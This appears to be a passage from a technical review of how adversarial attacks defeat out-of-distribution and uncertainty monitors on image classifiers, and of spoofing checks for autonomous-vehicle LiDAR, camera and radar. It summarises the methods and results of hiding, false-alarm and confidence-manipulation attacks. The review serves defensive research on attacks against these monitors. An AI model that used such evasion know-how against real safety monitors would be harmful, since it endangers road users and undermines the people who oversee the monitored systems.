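The last detector estimates an image's density, a measure of how closely its features match those of training images with the same label. To defeat it, Carlini and Wagner added a penalty to the attack's objective that applied whenever an image's density was below the training median. The resulting images had a higher density than half of the training digits, but the extra distortion was large enough for people to begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, the detector was no use even against an attack that wasn't designed to evade it, because 80% of the attacked images had a higher density than their originals.

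A failed attack is weak evidence that a detector is robust. One of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner attacked switched off random parts of the network and measured how much the output varied. It still caught 60% of the images from the first attack designed to evade it, because the attack's objective was hard to optimise. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) report in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* that Carlini and Wagner eventually bypassed this detector on CIFAR-10 with a 98% success rate, although the perturbation was notably large.

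### Making unfamiliar inputs look familiar

An adversary can start with an image from outside the training distribution instead of a picture of a known object. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) perturbed such images until the classifier assigned a chosen label with high confidence. The attack raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence on unfamiliar images from 0.53 to 1.00. ODIN and a second detector could catch close to 85% of the unaltered images but missed up to 99.8% of the attacked ones.

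The second detector relied on a classifier trained to be unsure about unfamiliar images. Attacks succeeded against it 47.1% of the time, compared with 81.6% for ODIN, although these figures come from different sets of unfamiliar images. Sehwag and colleagues point out that an adversary who wants a confident wrong label already has the same goal as one who wants to evade a confidence-based detector.

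Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, measured hiding and false alarms separately. They used ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over six sets of unfamiliar images. They attacked only the unfamiliar images to measure hiding, and only the CIFAR-10 images to measure false alarms. The table gives the AUROC of three scores with no added defence.

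| Score | Attack | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Hiding | 57.81 | 25.06 | 3.76 |
| Energy | Hiding | 55.20 | 22.85 | 3.24 |
| ODIN | Hiding | 52.57 | 25.85 | 5.62 |
| Maximum softmax probability | False alarm | 68.44 | 48.73 | 27.89 |
| Energy | False alarm | 72.34 | 51.22 | 20.79 |
| ODIN | False alarm | 69.08 | 50.43 | 24.81 |

A hiding attack that changes each pixel by less than 1% of the brightness range brings all three scores close to chance. At the usual threshold, the softmax detector accepts 92.59% of those images, and 99.99% when pixels can change by up to 8/255. Stoica and colleagues argue that ODIN has some protection against hiding because it already nudges every image towards a higher score. On CIFAR-10, ODIN beat the softmax score by at most about two points, and at 2/255 it did worse.

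False alarms were harder to produce than hidden inputs on CIFAR-10, but not for every score on CIFAR-100. There, perturbations of up to 8/255 reduced the energy score's AUROC to 2.11 under false-alarm attacks and 5.23 under hiding attacks. The softmax score's AUROC under false-alarm attacks was higher, at 18.46, possibly because the top probability can't fall below one divided by the number of classes, whereas energy has no lower limit.

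### Distance scores as targets

These attacks can also work against detectors that measure distance from the training data, because small pixel changes move the features and therefore change the distance. In the earlier example, the wide feature has variance 4 and the narrow one has variance 0.01, so an input 1 unit from the class centre on both has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 0.25 + 100. Moving the narrow feature 0.1 back towards the centre lowers the total by 19, while moving the wide feature by the same amount lowers it by only about 0.05. The feature that made the input easy to flag is therefore also the most useful one for a hiding attack to change. A false-alarm attack can use it too, since moving an ordinary input's narrow feature 0.5 away from the centre adds 25.

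Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, attacked a large Vision Transformer pretrained on a very large image collection and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. A barely visible change to a picture of an aeroplane, a class absent from CIFAR-100, reduced its Mahalanobis distance from about 2,800 to about 600, below the 1,000 or so typical of familiar images. Attacking a familiar picture of a crab raised its distance from about 1,000 to 2,800.

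Fort then ran hiding attacks on 128 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 1/255. The table also includes CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. The CLIP detector computes the image's highest match score with any familiar class name minus its highest score with any unfamiliar one.

| Score | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 94.28 | 27.48 |
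| Mahalanobis distance | 97.98 | 41.33 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 97.11 | 71.84 |
| CLIP with class names | 94.68 | Below 10 |

The relative distance may do better because an attack that tries to evade the detector gains nothing from movements that the background term cancels. The plain distance did better when Lorenz and colleagues used PGD against the classifier alone, so a defender choosing between the two would have to guess which attack to expect.

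Image size makes a large difference. CIFAR images measure 32 by 32 pixels, and Fort enlarged them to 384 by 384 before attacking them, which gave the attack 144 times as many pixel values to adjust. In a smaller test that altered the images before enlargement, plain Mahalanobis distance kept an AUROC of 93.11 and the relative version 90.13, so the relative version lost its advantage. Camera frames have far more pixels than CIFAR images, so the figures for enlarged images may be a better guide to a camera's vulnerability, although an enlarged thumbnail is a poor substitute for a detailed photograph.

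Strong performance without an attack did not predict performance under one. Mahalanobis distance separated CIFAR-100 from pictures of house numbers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.40, but an attack with a budget of 1/255 reduced the AUROC to 34.47. Averaging the scores of two models helped somewhat. In a test on 224 by 224 pixel images, the attacked models had AUROCs of 56.14 and 54.94 separately and 68.67 when averaged, or 78.64 when averaged using relative distances.

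### Correct labels with the wrong confidence

An attack can damage a monitor without changing any of the classifier's labels. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that lowers a network's confidence in its correct outputs and raises its confidence in its mistakes. An operator who tracked only accuracy would not notice it. The perturbations can also be smaller than usual, because the attack doesn't have to push an image across the boundary between two classes.

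The attack's targets included EfficientNet, an ImageNet classifier with 77.67% accuracy. The attackers had full access to the network and could change each pixel value by just over one brightness step out of 255. The attack left the network's accuracy unchanged but made nearly all of its 20% most confident outputs wrong. The network already mislabelled about 22 images in 100, and the attack moved most of those mistakes to the top of the confidence ranking. In one example, the network became more confident that a pair of binoculars was a tank than that a real tank was one.

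Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, a network with an extra output that learns which predictions to reject. Without an attack, 0.67% of the predictions it accepted were wrong. The error rate rose to 7.72% when the attack targeted the extra output and to 8.29% when it targeted the softmax probability. An adversary may therefore be able to defeat a monitor without knowing which score it uses.

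This attack requires the adversary to know the correct label, or to have another accurate model that supplies it, to decide whether to raise or lower the confidence. Ledda and colleagues avoided this requirement by lowering uncertainty for every attacked input, whether the model's prediction was right or wrong. They tested the attack on deep ensembles, which compare the outputs of several separately trained networks, and Monte Carlo dropout, which compares repeated runs of one network with random parts switched off. Without an attack, both methods tended to reject CIFAR-100 images before CIFAR-10 images, as they should for a model trained on CIFAR-10. As the perturbations of the CIFAR-100 images grew, this order began to reverse.

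Ensembles were the least robust method in that study, but Galil and El-Yaniv found them more resilient than a single network. The findings are compatible because the first study compared ensembles mainly with dropout, while the second compared them with an ordinary softmax score.

Ledda and colleagues found that when an attack also had to change the label, uncertainty rose and then fell, as in the earlier logit example. Producing a wrong label with low uncertainty can therefore require a larger budget than lowering uncertainty alone. The exception was a method that gives an image the label of the nearest class centre and uses the distance to that centre as the uncertainty. Moving the image's features towards a wrong centre both changes the label and lowers the uncertainty.

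They also attacked a model that labels every pixel in a photograph. Uncertainty is usually high around the edges of objects and where the model has missed an object. In two examples, the attack pushed every pixel's label towards the most common class, usually the background, and this reduced uncertainty across the whole picture. An object could then disappear from the output without leaving a patch of high uncertainty where it had been.

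### False alarms as denial of service

An adversary who can trigger the detector's flag at will can make a system discard good outputs. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) classifies this as an attack on availability and gives the example of a hospital that orders more tests whenever a model is uncertain. An adversary could overload the hospital with unnecessary tests without knowing any patient's correct diagnosis.

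In a vehicle, each flag might trigger braking or a handover to the driver. Suppose a camera model labels 950 of 1,000 frames correctly and its monitor normally flags 50. A false-alarm attack on every frame could deprive the vehicle of all 950 correct outputs, even though the classifier is as accurate as before.

The defender could respond by lowering the threshold, but this would let more unfamiliar images pass. In Stoica and colleagues' false-alarm tests, FPR95 is the share of unaltered, unfamiliar images that pass once the threshold accepts 95% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images. For the softmax score, it was 74.24% at a budget of 2/255, 92.40% at 4/255 and 99.53% at 8/255. If false alarms persuade an operator to relax the monitor or switch it off, the adversary no longer needs a hiding attack.

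Sehwag and colleagues produced a similar effect in Clarifai's commercial content-moderation service, making it classify plainly harmless pictures as objectionable with high confidence. The error was in the label, not in an OOD score, but a website relying on the service would still have blocked acceptable pictures.

### How much does the attacker have to know?

Most of these figures assume white-box access, but an outsider will rarely have the weights of a car's vision model, so the experiments may overstate what a real attacker could do. Evidence from attackers with less knowledge suggests that secrecy weakens the attacks, though how much depends on how closely the attacker can imitate the target.

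Galil and El-Yaniv computed perturbations on ten ResNet-50 networks and applied them to other networks whose weights they did not use. The table gives the error rate among accepted outputs, averaged over all possible thresholds, with perturbations limited to 0.005 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

| Attacked network | No attack | Black-box attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 6.9% | 18.5% | 55.3% |
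| ResNet-50 | 7.0% | 43.7% | 55.5% |

The black-box attack did most of the damage that the white-box attack did when the target had the same design as the ten substitute models, but only about a quarter as much as the white-box attack on EfficientNet. With ten times the budget, the black-box figure for EfficientNet rose to 30.1%. Even the black-box attacker had considerable help, including the target's predicted label and the correct label for each image.

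Carlini and Wagner trained the attacker's copy of a defended classifier on half of the training data and the target on the other half. Attacks computed on the copy succeeded against the target 98% of the time, but their average distortion was 5.3, compared with 2.26 for an attacker with full access. Against the feature-density detector, an attacker with only 5% of the training data needed no extra distortion, though this attacker had full access to the classifier. In both cases the attacker knew what kind of detector was in use.

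Without a copy of the model, Sehwag and colleagues estimated the moderation service's gradients from its answers to their queries. This method requires a system that accepts many queries and reports its probabilities, which a passing car does not. An adversary might be able to buy and study the same model of car, but would still have to get useful outputs from its software.

Some evidence supports the critic. Stoica and colleagues report that black-box attacks with perturbations of up to 8/255 could not reliably degrade the defended score they propose. However, they give no figures and don't extend the claim to the undefended scores in their tables. Fort calculated his attacks from the detector's gradients, so his results don't show whether attacks on Mahalanobis distance transfer between large pretrained models. Ledda and colleagues left black-box and transfer tests of their 2023 attacks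 to future work.

An attacker who knows the network must still get the perturbation to the model's input. A change of 1/255 per pixel is easy to make in a stored image but hard to deliver through a lens. Sehwag and colleagues avoided this problem by dropping the limit on visible changes. They designed custom signs and logos that a traffic-sign classifier mistook for real road signs, and made them work under varying light and from different angles.

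## What has been measured on attacked cameras, LiDAR and radar?

Most published detection rates for attacked sensors are for fake objects in LiDAR scans. In the best result below, a check that compares each scan with earlier ones caught more than 95% of clearly drawn fakes and raised false alarms on 4.5% of clean scans. None of the rates in this section comes from a standard OOD score such as softmax confidence, energy or Mahalanobis distance.

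The 2025 survey by Zhang, Luo and colleagues sorts defences for autonomous vehicles into seven classes. Two combine several sensors, one to recognise objects and the other to locate the vehicle. The rest are checks on hardware or raw signals, more robust AI models, consistency checks, monitors on the control software, and agreement between vehicles. OOD detection is not one of the seven. Consistency checks come closest, but they detect observations that contradict each other, whereas an OOD score measures how unusual a single input is.

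### When a false object looks real

If forged cars produce exactly the same points as real cars, "car" is the correct label for the input, and the error is in the sensor data. Any score computed from those points would then separate forged cars from real ones with an AUROC of 50%, which is chance level, however good the network was.

An attacker needs fewer LiDAR points to fake an object that is farther away. In *Shadow-Catcher*, Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020) counted the points on labelled objects in KITTI, a set of driving recordings from Karlsruhe. A pedestrian returned 455 points on average at 5 to 10 metres, but only 207 at 10 to 15 metres. They assumed an attacker could inject up to 200 points, which is less than half the average for the nearer pedestrian but almost all of it for the farther one. A detector that checks for missing points would therefore have a good chance of catching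 a fake pedestrian at 7 metres but little chance at 12.

The limit of 200 points is now too low, since a later attack controlled about 7,000 points across a wide sector. Controlling many points is still easier than placing each one where a pedestrian's surface would be. Hau and colleagues conclude that no defence would be viable against an adversary who could match the LiDAR's point density. This applies to a detector that reads only one scan, but it is too broad as a general claim because a second vehicle or the raw signal could still expose the forgery.

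Running several models on the same data does not solve the problem. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a vehicle in which several perception models vote and an anomaly monitor checks for unfamiliar objects. If the monitor detects one, the vehicle switches to a simpler method that classifies clusters of LiDAR points by size and shape. The design is meant for faulty components and unfamiliar scenes. Given a convincing cluster of false points, the voting models and the simpler method could all detect a car, and the anomaly monitor could classify it as familiar.

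A spoofed car that looks normal in one scan may look abnormal across several, because real cars rarely appear suddenly in the middle of an empty lane.

### Comparing scans over time

*ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) estimates how the points moved over the previous ten scans, which cover about one second. It shifts the old points to where they should be now, overlays them on the new scan, and uses a clustering algorithm to group neighbouring points. It discards any group that contains old points, because those points link the group to earlier scans. It treats groups made up entirely of new points as evidence of spoofing, because nothing in the earlier scans accounts for them.

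Fake points can distort the motion estimate when real points from the previous scan are matched to them. To limit this, the method minimises *L* = *L*chamfer + 2*L*coherence. The first term is the sum of squared distances from each point to its nearest neighbour in the other scan. The second grows when points in the same cluster move differently, which discourages estimates that split up a real car's points to match a fake car. Replacing this objective with a single distance measure that accounts for point density reduced detection of fake cyclists from 98.3% to 92.9%.

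The team compared ADoPT with two earlier checks on driving recordings from nuScenes, to which researchers had added simulated fake objects of up to 200 points. CARLO, from 2020, checks whether laser rays pass through space that a solid object should block. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021), by You, Hau and Demetriou, introduced 3D-TC2, which predicts how objects should move and compares this with the boxes an object detector draws. The table includes 3D-TC2 with two such detectors, PointPillars and SECOND.

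| Check | False alarms | Fake cars caught | Fake cyclists caught | Fake pedestrians caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | 47.2% | 48.0% | 49.4% | 48.0% |
| 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 20.7% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 56.9% |
| 3D-TC2 with SECOND | 19.6% | 98.3% | 45.8% | 47.5% |
| ADoPT | 4.5% | 97.2% | 98.3% | 95.2% |

On nuScenes data, CARLO flagged attacked and clean scans at nearly the same rate, so it was no better than chance. Hau and colleagues report good accuracy on fake vehicles in the denser KITTI scans. The difference in density may explain the gap, because CARLO relies on real vehicles returning many points.

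The results for 3D-TC2 depend heavily on the object detector, because 3D-TC2 cannot check a fake object unless the detector draws a box around it. Some of the fakes missed this way may be harmless, since the car will not brake for a fake cyclist that the detector overlooks.

The same doubt applies to a second test by Cho and colleagues, on 355 scans with fake cars of at most 64 points. ADoPT caught 85.4% of them with 9.3% false alarms, and 3D-TC2 with SECOND caught about 84% with 16.3%. But sparse attacks of this kind fool the object detector less than 21% of the time. If that held for these scans, most of the correct alarms were for tampering that had not fooled the object detector.

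ADoPT's figures are also optimistic because it tuned the clustering separately for each attack, and the type of attack on a real vehicle would not be known in advance. A cluster needed at least 17 closely spaced points when the fakes were dense, and 9 points with wider gaps when they were sparse. Even at the lower false-alarm rate of 4.5%, a detector checking ten LiDAR scans a second would raise about 27 false alarms a minute, although many would probably come in runs of similar scans.

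The published version took 2.1 seconds to run, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 29 metres. A coarser version took 0.7 seconds and kept about 87% of the accuracy. Most misses occurred when a fake touched a real object and the two merged into one cluster. Cho and colleagues consider these misses mostly harmless because the car has to avoid the real object anyway.

Their tests covered only fakes that appeared in a single scan. A fake that persisted would build up its own history unless the system deleted its points immediately, which the team proposes but did not test. This is a serious gap because existing spoofing techniques can sustain a moving ghost vehicle over many scans, according to Zhang, Luo and colleagues. Even when the ghost is at medium range, the car's prediction software may extend its path into a collision and trigger hard braking.

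### Shadows in the point cloud

A solid object blocks the laser and leaves an empty region, or shadow, behind it. If the LiDAR is mounted at height *H* and the far side of an object of height *h* is *d* metres away, the shadow on flat ground has length *l* = *dh*/(*H* − *h*). For example, if *H* is 2 metres, *h* is 1.5 metres and *d* is 8 metres, the shadow is 24 metres long. Hau and colleagues examined 120 KITTI scenes by hand and found shadows behind 597 of 607 real objects.

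A fake object casts an incomplete shadow at close range. The LiDAR normally keeps only the strongest return in each direction, so each false point replaces one real point behind it, and an attacker with 200 false points can remove at most 200 real ones. At 5 to 10 metres, a patch of ground 2 metres square returns 859 points on average, so many remain where the shadow should be. At 15 to 20 metres the same patch returns only 196, and the attacker could remove them all. Hau and colleagues put the useful range of their check, Shadow-Catcher, at about 10 metres.

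In this design, the attacker knows both the object detector and the check. Shadow-Catcher identified abnormal shadows with more than 94% accuracy for cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and took 3 to 21 milliseconds per object. Accuracy combines misses and false alarms in one number, so the result can't be compared directly with ADoPT's. The team also tried a false-alarm attack, which puts false points into the shadow of a real object to make it look fake. A second classifier distinguished this attack from a ghost object with 96% accuracy.

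The shadow check is less reliable when objects stand close together. The ten objects without a clear shadow included four of the 45 pedestrians, and one cause was a person standing in front of a vehicle. A car that ignored every object with a doubtful shadow might ignore a real person, so slowing down for flagged objects is safer. The check also has a range of only 10 metres, which leaves the medium-range ghost vehicle largely out of range.

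An obstacle that an attack hides from the object detector may still leave a shadow, an empty region behind it. In *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Hau and Demetriou (2022) search for these shadows and trace them back to whatever caused them. They report matching shadows to objects with high accuracy and estimating distances precisely. An attack that filled the empty region with random points, or emptied the whole sector around it, would probably leave no distinct shadow.

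### Patches and projections in front of cameras

A patch may cause a model to label a pedestrian as a car, but the box around the pedestrian still moves at walking pace. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) introduces PercepGuard, which checks whether an object's track fits its label. On real and simulated datasets, it detected 99% of attacks designed to evade this check, with 5% false alarms. Taking the vehicle's own speed into account made evasion much harder. The 99% figure does not cover the team's real-world experiments, which used patches shown on a display or projected onto a surface.

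Unlike a confidence score, PercepGuard can detect a wrong label assigned with high confidence, because the label still contradicts the object's apparent movement. To evade it, an attacker must also alter that movement over many frames. The check is less effective when two classes move alike, such as cars and vans. It also needs a track, so it cannot detect an attack that hides an object from the start.

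*PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses the camera to check other parts of the vehicle. It picks out distinctive points in the image, estimates their positions in three dimensions and predicts where they should appear in the next frame. A large mismatch between the predicted and observed positions suggests that some estimate is false. In one simulated attack, a false position drifted sideways by 0.2 units per frame, and the mismatch rose to 132, above the threshold of 40.

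When the vehicle's software stops reporting an obstacle, PhyScout extends the missing box from its last known position. If the image points inside the box still match, the obstacle is probably still there, so in this case a small mismatch triggers the alarm. An OOD score based only on the image would have no basis for flagging anything, because the image shows an ordinary car on an ordinary road.

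PhyScout detected every type of attack in simulation in under 100 milliseconds. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Xu, Deng and colleagues ran each attack in five scenes, with five normal and five attacked repetitions, and set thresholds between the highest error in normal runs and the lowest in attacked runs. They also produced the attacks by overwriting messages inside the driving software, so the camera images stayed clean. They acknowledge that a physical object could change the image points the method relies on. They report that the system remained robust in tests on a real vehicle.

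*PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines more kinds of evidence. It represents the objects in a scene, and the relationships between them over space and time, as a graph. It then assesses the whole scene using a conditional random field, a statistical model in which each label depends on the labels connected to it. The team tested PhySense on datasets and in real driving, and reports that it resisted attackers who knew about it. This is encouraging, but results from a system's own designers deserve some caution, because many early detectors failed once other researchers attacked them.

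### Agreement between sensors and vehicles

If two sensors measure the same object, each reading can be used to check the other. In *Spatial-Temporal Anomaly Detection for Sensor Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, Higgins, Jha and Wallom (2022) simulated three distance sensors in a row. If a sensor mounted 1 metre to the side measures 10.05 metres to an object, the sensor directly opposite the object should measure √(10.05² − 1²), or 10.00 metres. Over 500 normal runs the total mismatch averaged 0.13, so they set the alarm threshold at 0.27, which gave about 5% false alarms.

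They then overwrote one sensor's reading with 0.1 metres, to imitate a fake obstacle, or with 100 metres, to imitate a hidden one. Both changes raised the mismatch far above the limit. Errors this large are easy to detect, and the paper gives no detection rate. The check would also accept false readings that agree. Sensors reporting 5.10 and 5.00 metres are as consistent as sensors reporting 10.05 and 10.00, even if the object is really 10 metres away. A second check, on how fast each distance changes, could catch a sudden jump to 5 metres, but its limit has to allow for real emergencies.

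Deceiving different kinds of sensor together is harder than deceiving one, but possible. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe one attack that uses an object specially shaped so that neither the camera nor the LiDAR detects it. Another changes only the LiDAR data, but in a region where LiDAR dominates the combined result.

A single spoofer may not reach neighbouring vehicles, so their scans can be used to check the attacked vehicle's. In *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), each vehicle works out which areas contain an obstacle or are hidden behind one. If the attacked vehicle's scan shows an obstacle where a neighbour's scan shows open road, the obstacle is suspect. The method correctly identified each type of attack in tests on CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

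The method assumes that at most one attack happens at a time and that a spoofer can reach only one LiDAR. It can't resolve a dispute about an area that no other vehicle sees. An object shaped to evade LiDAR detectors may also deceive several vehicles at once, although its points remain in their raw scans. Vehicles also need honest, timely messages from their neighbours, and a false report would be another way to introduce a fake obstacle.

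### Jamming, radar and infrared

For crude interference, the clearest measured result still comes from the covered-pixel check on camera sensors, which uses the sensor's signal before any model interprets the picture. Some newer LiDARs apply the same principle by randomising the timing of their pulses or giving each pulse a recognisable pattern, so that pulses from another source do not match. Radars can vary their transmitted frequency unpredictably. Zhang, Luo and colleagues warn that each of these defences protects only one kind of sensor and that stronger spoofers can overcome them, as some already have with newer LiDARs.

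*Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, describes industry practice against GPS spoofing and physical attacks on radar and LiDAR as relatively mature compared with practice for vision models. The nuScenes results for CARLO and 3D-TC2 give some reason to doubt this assessment.

None of the experiments described here measured a standard OOD score on a camera blinded by light, on jammed or spoofed radar imagery, or on an attacked infrared or military target-recognition system. Such tests may exist, but an engineer without access to one would have to use work on ordinary corruption and digital attacks to infer how an energy or Mahalanobis score would behave. That inference is weak for a radar image with one plausible extra vehicle, because the image raises the same problem as a well-made LiDAR ghost.

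### How far do the digital results carry over?

Most of the checks above faced an artificial version of a physical attack, and often an attacker who ignored them.

| Check | Source of the attacked data | Did the attack try to evade the check? |
|---|---|---|
| ADoPT | Simulated points in recorded scans | No |
| Shadow-Catcher | Fake objects in recorded scans | Yes |
| PercepGuard | Real and simulated datasets | Yes |
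| PhyScout | Overwritten messages in a simulator | No, in the runs above |
| Distance-sensor check | Overwritten readings in a simulation | No |
| Agreement between vehicles | Simulated driving | No |

Some results from digital attacks are probably too pessimistic, because an outsider can seldom control exact pixel values through a lens. Zhang, Luo and colleagues argue that defenders can use this imprecision to detect attacks, if they can distinguish it from ordinary variation in weather, lighting and sensor noise.

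The limits offer less protection against patches and fake objects. Attackers can optimise a patch to work across many distances, angles and lighting conditions. If a printed patch caused mistakes as confident as those caused by digital patches, it would defeat the energy score in the same way, even if nobody had designed it to evade the detector.

The results for the consistency checks are biased in the opposite direction. A 95% detection rate against an attacker who ignores the check is weak evidence of how well it detects one who adapts to it, so the results for Shadow-Catcher and PercepGuard are more informative than ADoPT's higher figures for some objects. Evading a consistency check is also harder than evading a softmax score, because the attacker must meet constraints on geometry or motion in the outside world as well as control a function of the pixels.

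Attackers can also combine methods in ways that a test of each method alone would miss. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe a patch that makes an object detector fail only when sound waves disturb the camera's stabiliser. A monitor tested on the patch without the sound would correctly accept the detector's output, but the test would not show how the monitor behaves once the sound begins.

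## Which assumptions about degradation fail against an adversary?

Engineers often test a monitor on degraded inputs, measure how often it misses, and combine these miss rates into a figure for the whole system. This calculation relies on the six assumptions below, which can be reasonable for fog, noise or dirt. An adversary can break all of them, sometimes just by repeating an attack that has already worked.

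### Degradation is independent of the model

Fog, sensor noise and dirt on the lens occur independently of which pixels a network is most sensitive to, so an engineer can estimate their effect by sampling typical damage. Projected gradient descent (PGD) breaks this assumption of independence because it uses the model's own gradients to choose the change to the input.

Suppose a score is a weighted sum of *n* pixel values, every weight has size *w*, and every pixel changes by ε. If the signs of the changes are random, the changes mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about ε*w*√*n*. If an adversary gives each change the same sign as its weight, the score moves by ε*wn*, which is √*n* times as far. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so the adversary's change moves the score about 388 times as far as a typical random change of the same size. Real networks aren't linear, but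 the example helps explain why a model can tolerate random noise of a given size and still fail under a PGD attack of that size.

The adversary may not need to compute a new perturbation for every frame. Sayyed and colleagues distinguish perturbations tailored to one input from universal ones, which work on a wide range of inputs. They also describe attacks that use shadows, raindrops or laser beams. Performance on a test set of randomly placed raindrops would be a poor guide to performance on raindrops whose positions an optimiser had chosen.

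The assumption holds best for crude jamming. A light that saturates the whole frame produces the same white image whichever network receives it.

### Worse outputs receive lower scores

Random damage removes information, which tends to cause both mistakes and low confidence, so rejecting low-confidence outputs often removes a disproportionate share of the errors. An adversary can cause mistakes without lowering confidence, as PGD does when it makes a model more confident in wrong labels than in right ones. Distance scores similarly rely on mistakes occurring alongside unusual features, and a hiding attack can cause mistakes without producing such features.

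Suppose 1,000 ordinary outputs score above a threshold of 0.95 and 20 of them are wrong, an error rate of 2%. If an adversary adds 100 wrong outputs that all score 0.99, the error rate among accepted outputs rises to 120/1,100, or 10.9%.

Raising the threshold increases the error rate among accepted outputs because it removes ordinary outputs and leaves every attacked one. If a threshold of 0.98 keeps 500 of the ordinary outputs, including five errors, and all 100 attacked outputs, which are all wrong, then 105 of the 600 accepted outputs are errors, or 17.5%.

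### Conditions match those used to set the threshold

A threshold that accepts 95% of clean frames in testing will accept about 95% on the road only if the two sets of frames are alike. Conformal anomaly detection turns this idea into a precise guarantee. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, set aside *n* clean calibration examples that the detector has not trained on. For a new input *x*, they compute

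*p*(*x*) = (1 + number of calibration examples scoring no higher than *x*) / (*n* + 1).

With 999 calibration frames, a new frame that scores above only 29 of them has *p* = 30/1,000 = 0.03. To limit false alarms to 5%, the detector flags every frame with *p* ≤ 0.05, including this one.

The guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning every ordering of the data is equally likely. If the new frame is exchangeable with the calibration frames, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has a 5% chance of being among the lowest 50. This holds however the network computes the score.

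The conformal guarantee holds even when the score is useless. A detector that gave each frame a random number would flag 5% of clean frames and also 5% of attacked ones. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) warns that a weak score can produce valid *p*-values but few true detections. The guarantee limits false alarms on clean frames but does not limit misses. It does not cover attacked frames, because they are not exchangeable with clean ones, so an attack meant to cause false alarms could get every frame flagged without contradicting the 5% limit.

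Even for clean frames, the 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected. The actual rate varies between sets, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points for sets of 99 frames and about 0.7 points for sets of 999. Bates and colleagues offer stricter *p*-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, though these sometimes lead to more missed detections.

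Combining frames creates another problem, because all their *p*-values depend on the same calibration set. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's test, a standard way of pooling *p*-values, can then raise too many false alarms. For a large batch three times the size of the calibration set, a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% becomes 20.5%.

Driving video violates exchangeability even without an attack, since each frame resembles the one before it. Cai and Koutsoukos (2022) make this point in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* and add that tests on single frames can raise many false alarms. One version of their detector generates several variations of each frame and computes a *p*-value for each. In a simulated emergency-braking system, their approach detected unfamiliar rain in less than a second with very few false alarms. It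 also detected painted lines designed to steer a self-driving car along a chosen path. They consider physical attacks that target both a network and its defence underexplored, so the result with painted lines is preliminary.

Other researchers have relaxed the requirement. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) cites a proof that one common conformal method still provides a guarantee, though a weaker one, for many kinds of non-exchangeable data. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) proposes a detector meant to handle shifts in real signals. But if a threshold adapts to recent scores, an adversary might lower those scores slowly enough to bring the threshold down with them.

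An engineer could also monitor the *p*-values, which should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 when the data are exchangeable. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) constructs a very large change in the data that no test of the *p*-values can detect. In its example, *X* and *Y* each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The score is the probability density of *Y* given *X*, which depends only on *Y* − *X*/2. Moving the averages of *X* and *Y* from (0, 0) to (2, 2) changes the average of *Y* − *X*/2 from 0 to 1, and the test detected this easily. Moving them to (20, 10) leaves that average at 0, so the *p*-values stay evenly spread.

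Predictions of *Y* from *X* remained valid after the larger move, so missing it did no harm in this example. Mahalanobis distance would also have detected it. Hallberg Szabadváry suggests that an adversary who knew the score might be able to design such a change, but it is an open question whether one exists for the scores people use in practice.

### Successive frames fail independently

Suppose a detector misses 10% of attacked frames. If whatever causes the first miss persists, the chance of missing ten frames in a row is also 10%. If the misses were independent, that chance would be 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, and detection would be almost certain within ten frames, which take a third of a second.

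Partial dependence is nearly as bad. If a miss on one frame raises the chance of missing the next to 90%, the chance of missing ten in a row is 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or 3.9%. That is almost 400 million times the figure for independent frames.

Independence is most plausible for electronic noise that changes from frame to frame. It fails for dirt, because the same smear covers the same part of every picture. An adversary can deliberately look for a miss that repeats. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) found handwritten letters that a trained classifier mislabelled and put many copies of them in the test set. A detector that scores each letter separately must accept all the copies of a letter or flag them all.

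The 10% miss rate affects how long an adversary who can search in this way takes to find an input that the detector misses. That input may then work nearly every time. Real frames are never identical, but a universal perturbation or a well-made patch could have much the same effect on all of them.

### Separate sensors fail independently

Two sensors that each fail on 1% of frames will fail together on one frame in 10,000 if their failures are independent, and on one in 100 if they always fail together. In general, the rate is *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is each sensor's failure rate and ρ is the correlation between failures. A correlation of 0.1 gives a rate of 0.00109, about 11 times the independent rate. Heavy rain could produce such a correlation between camera and LiDAR failures even without an adversary.

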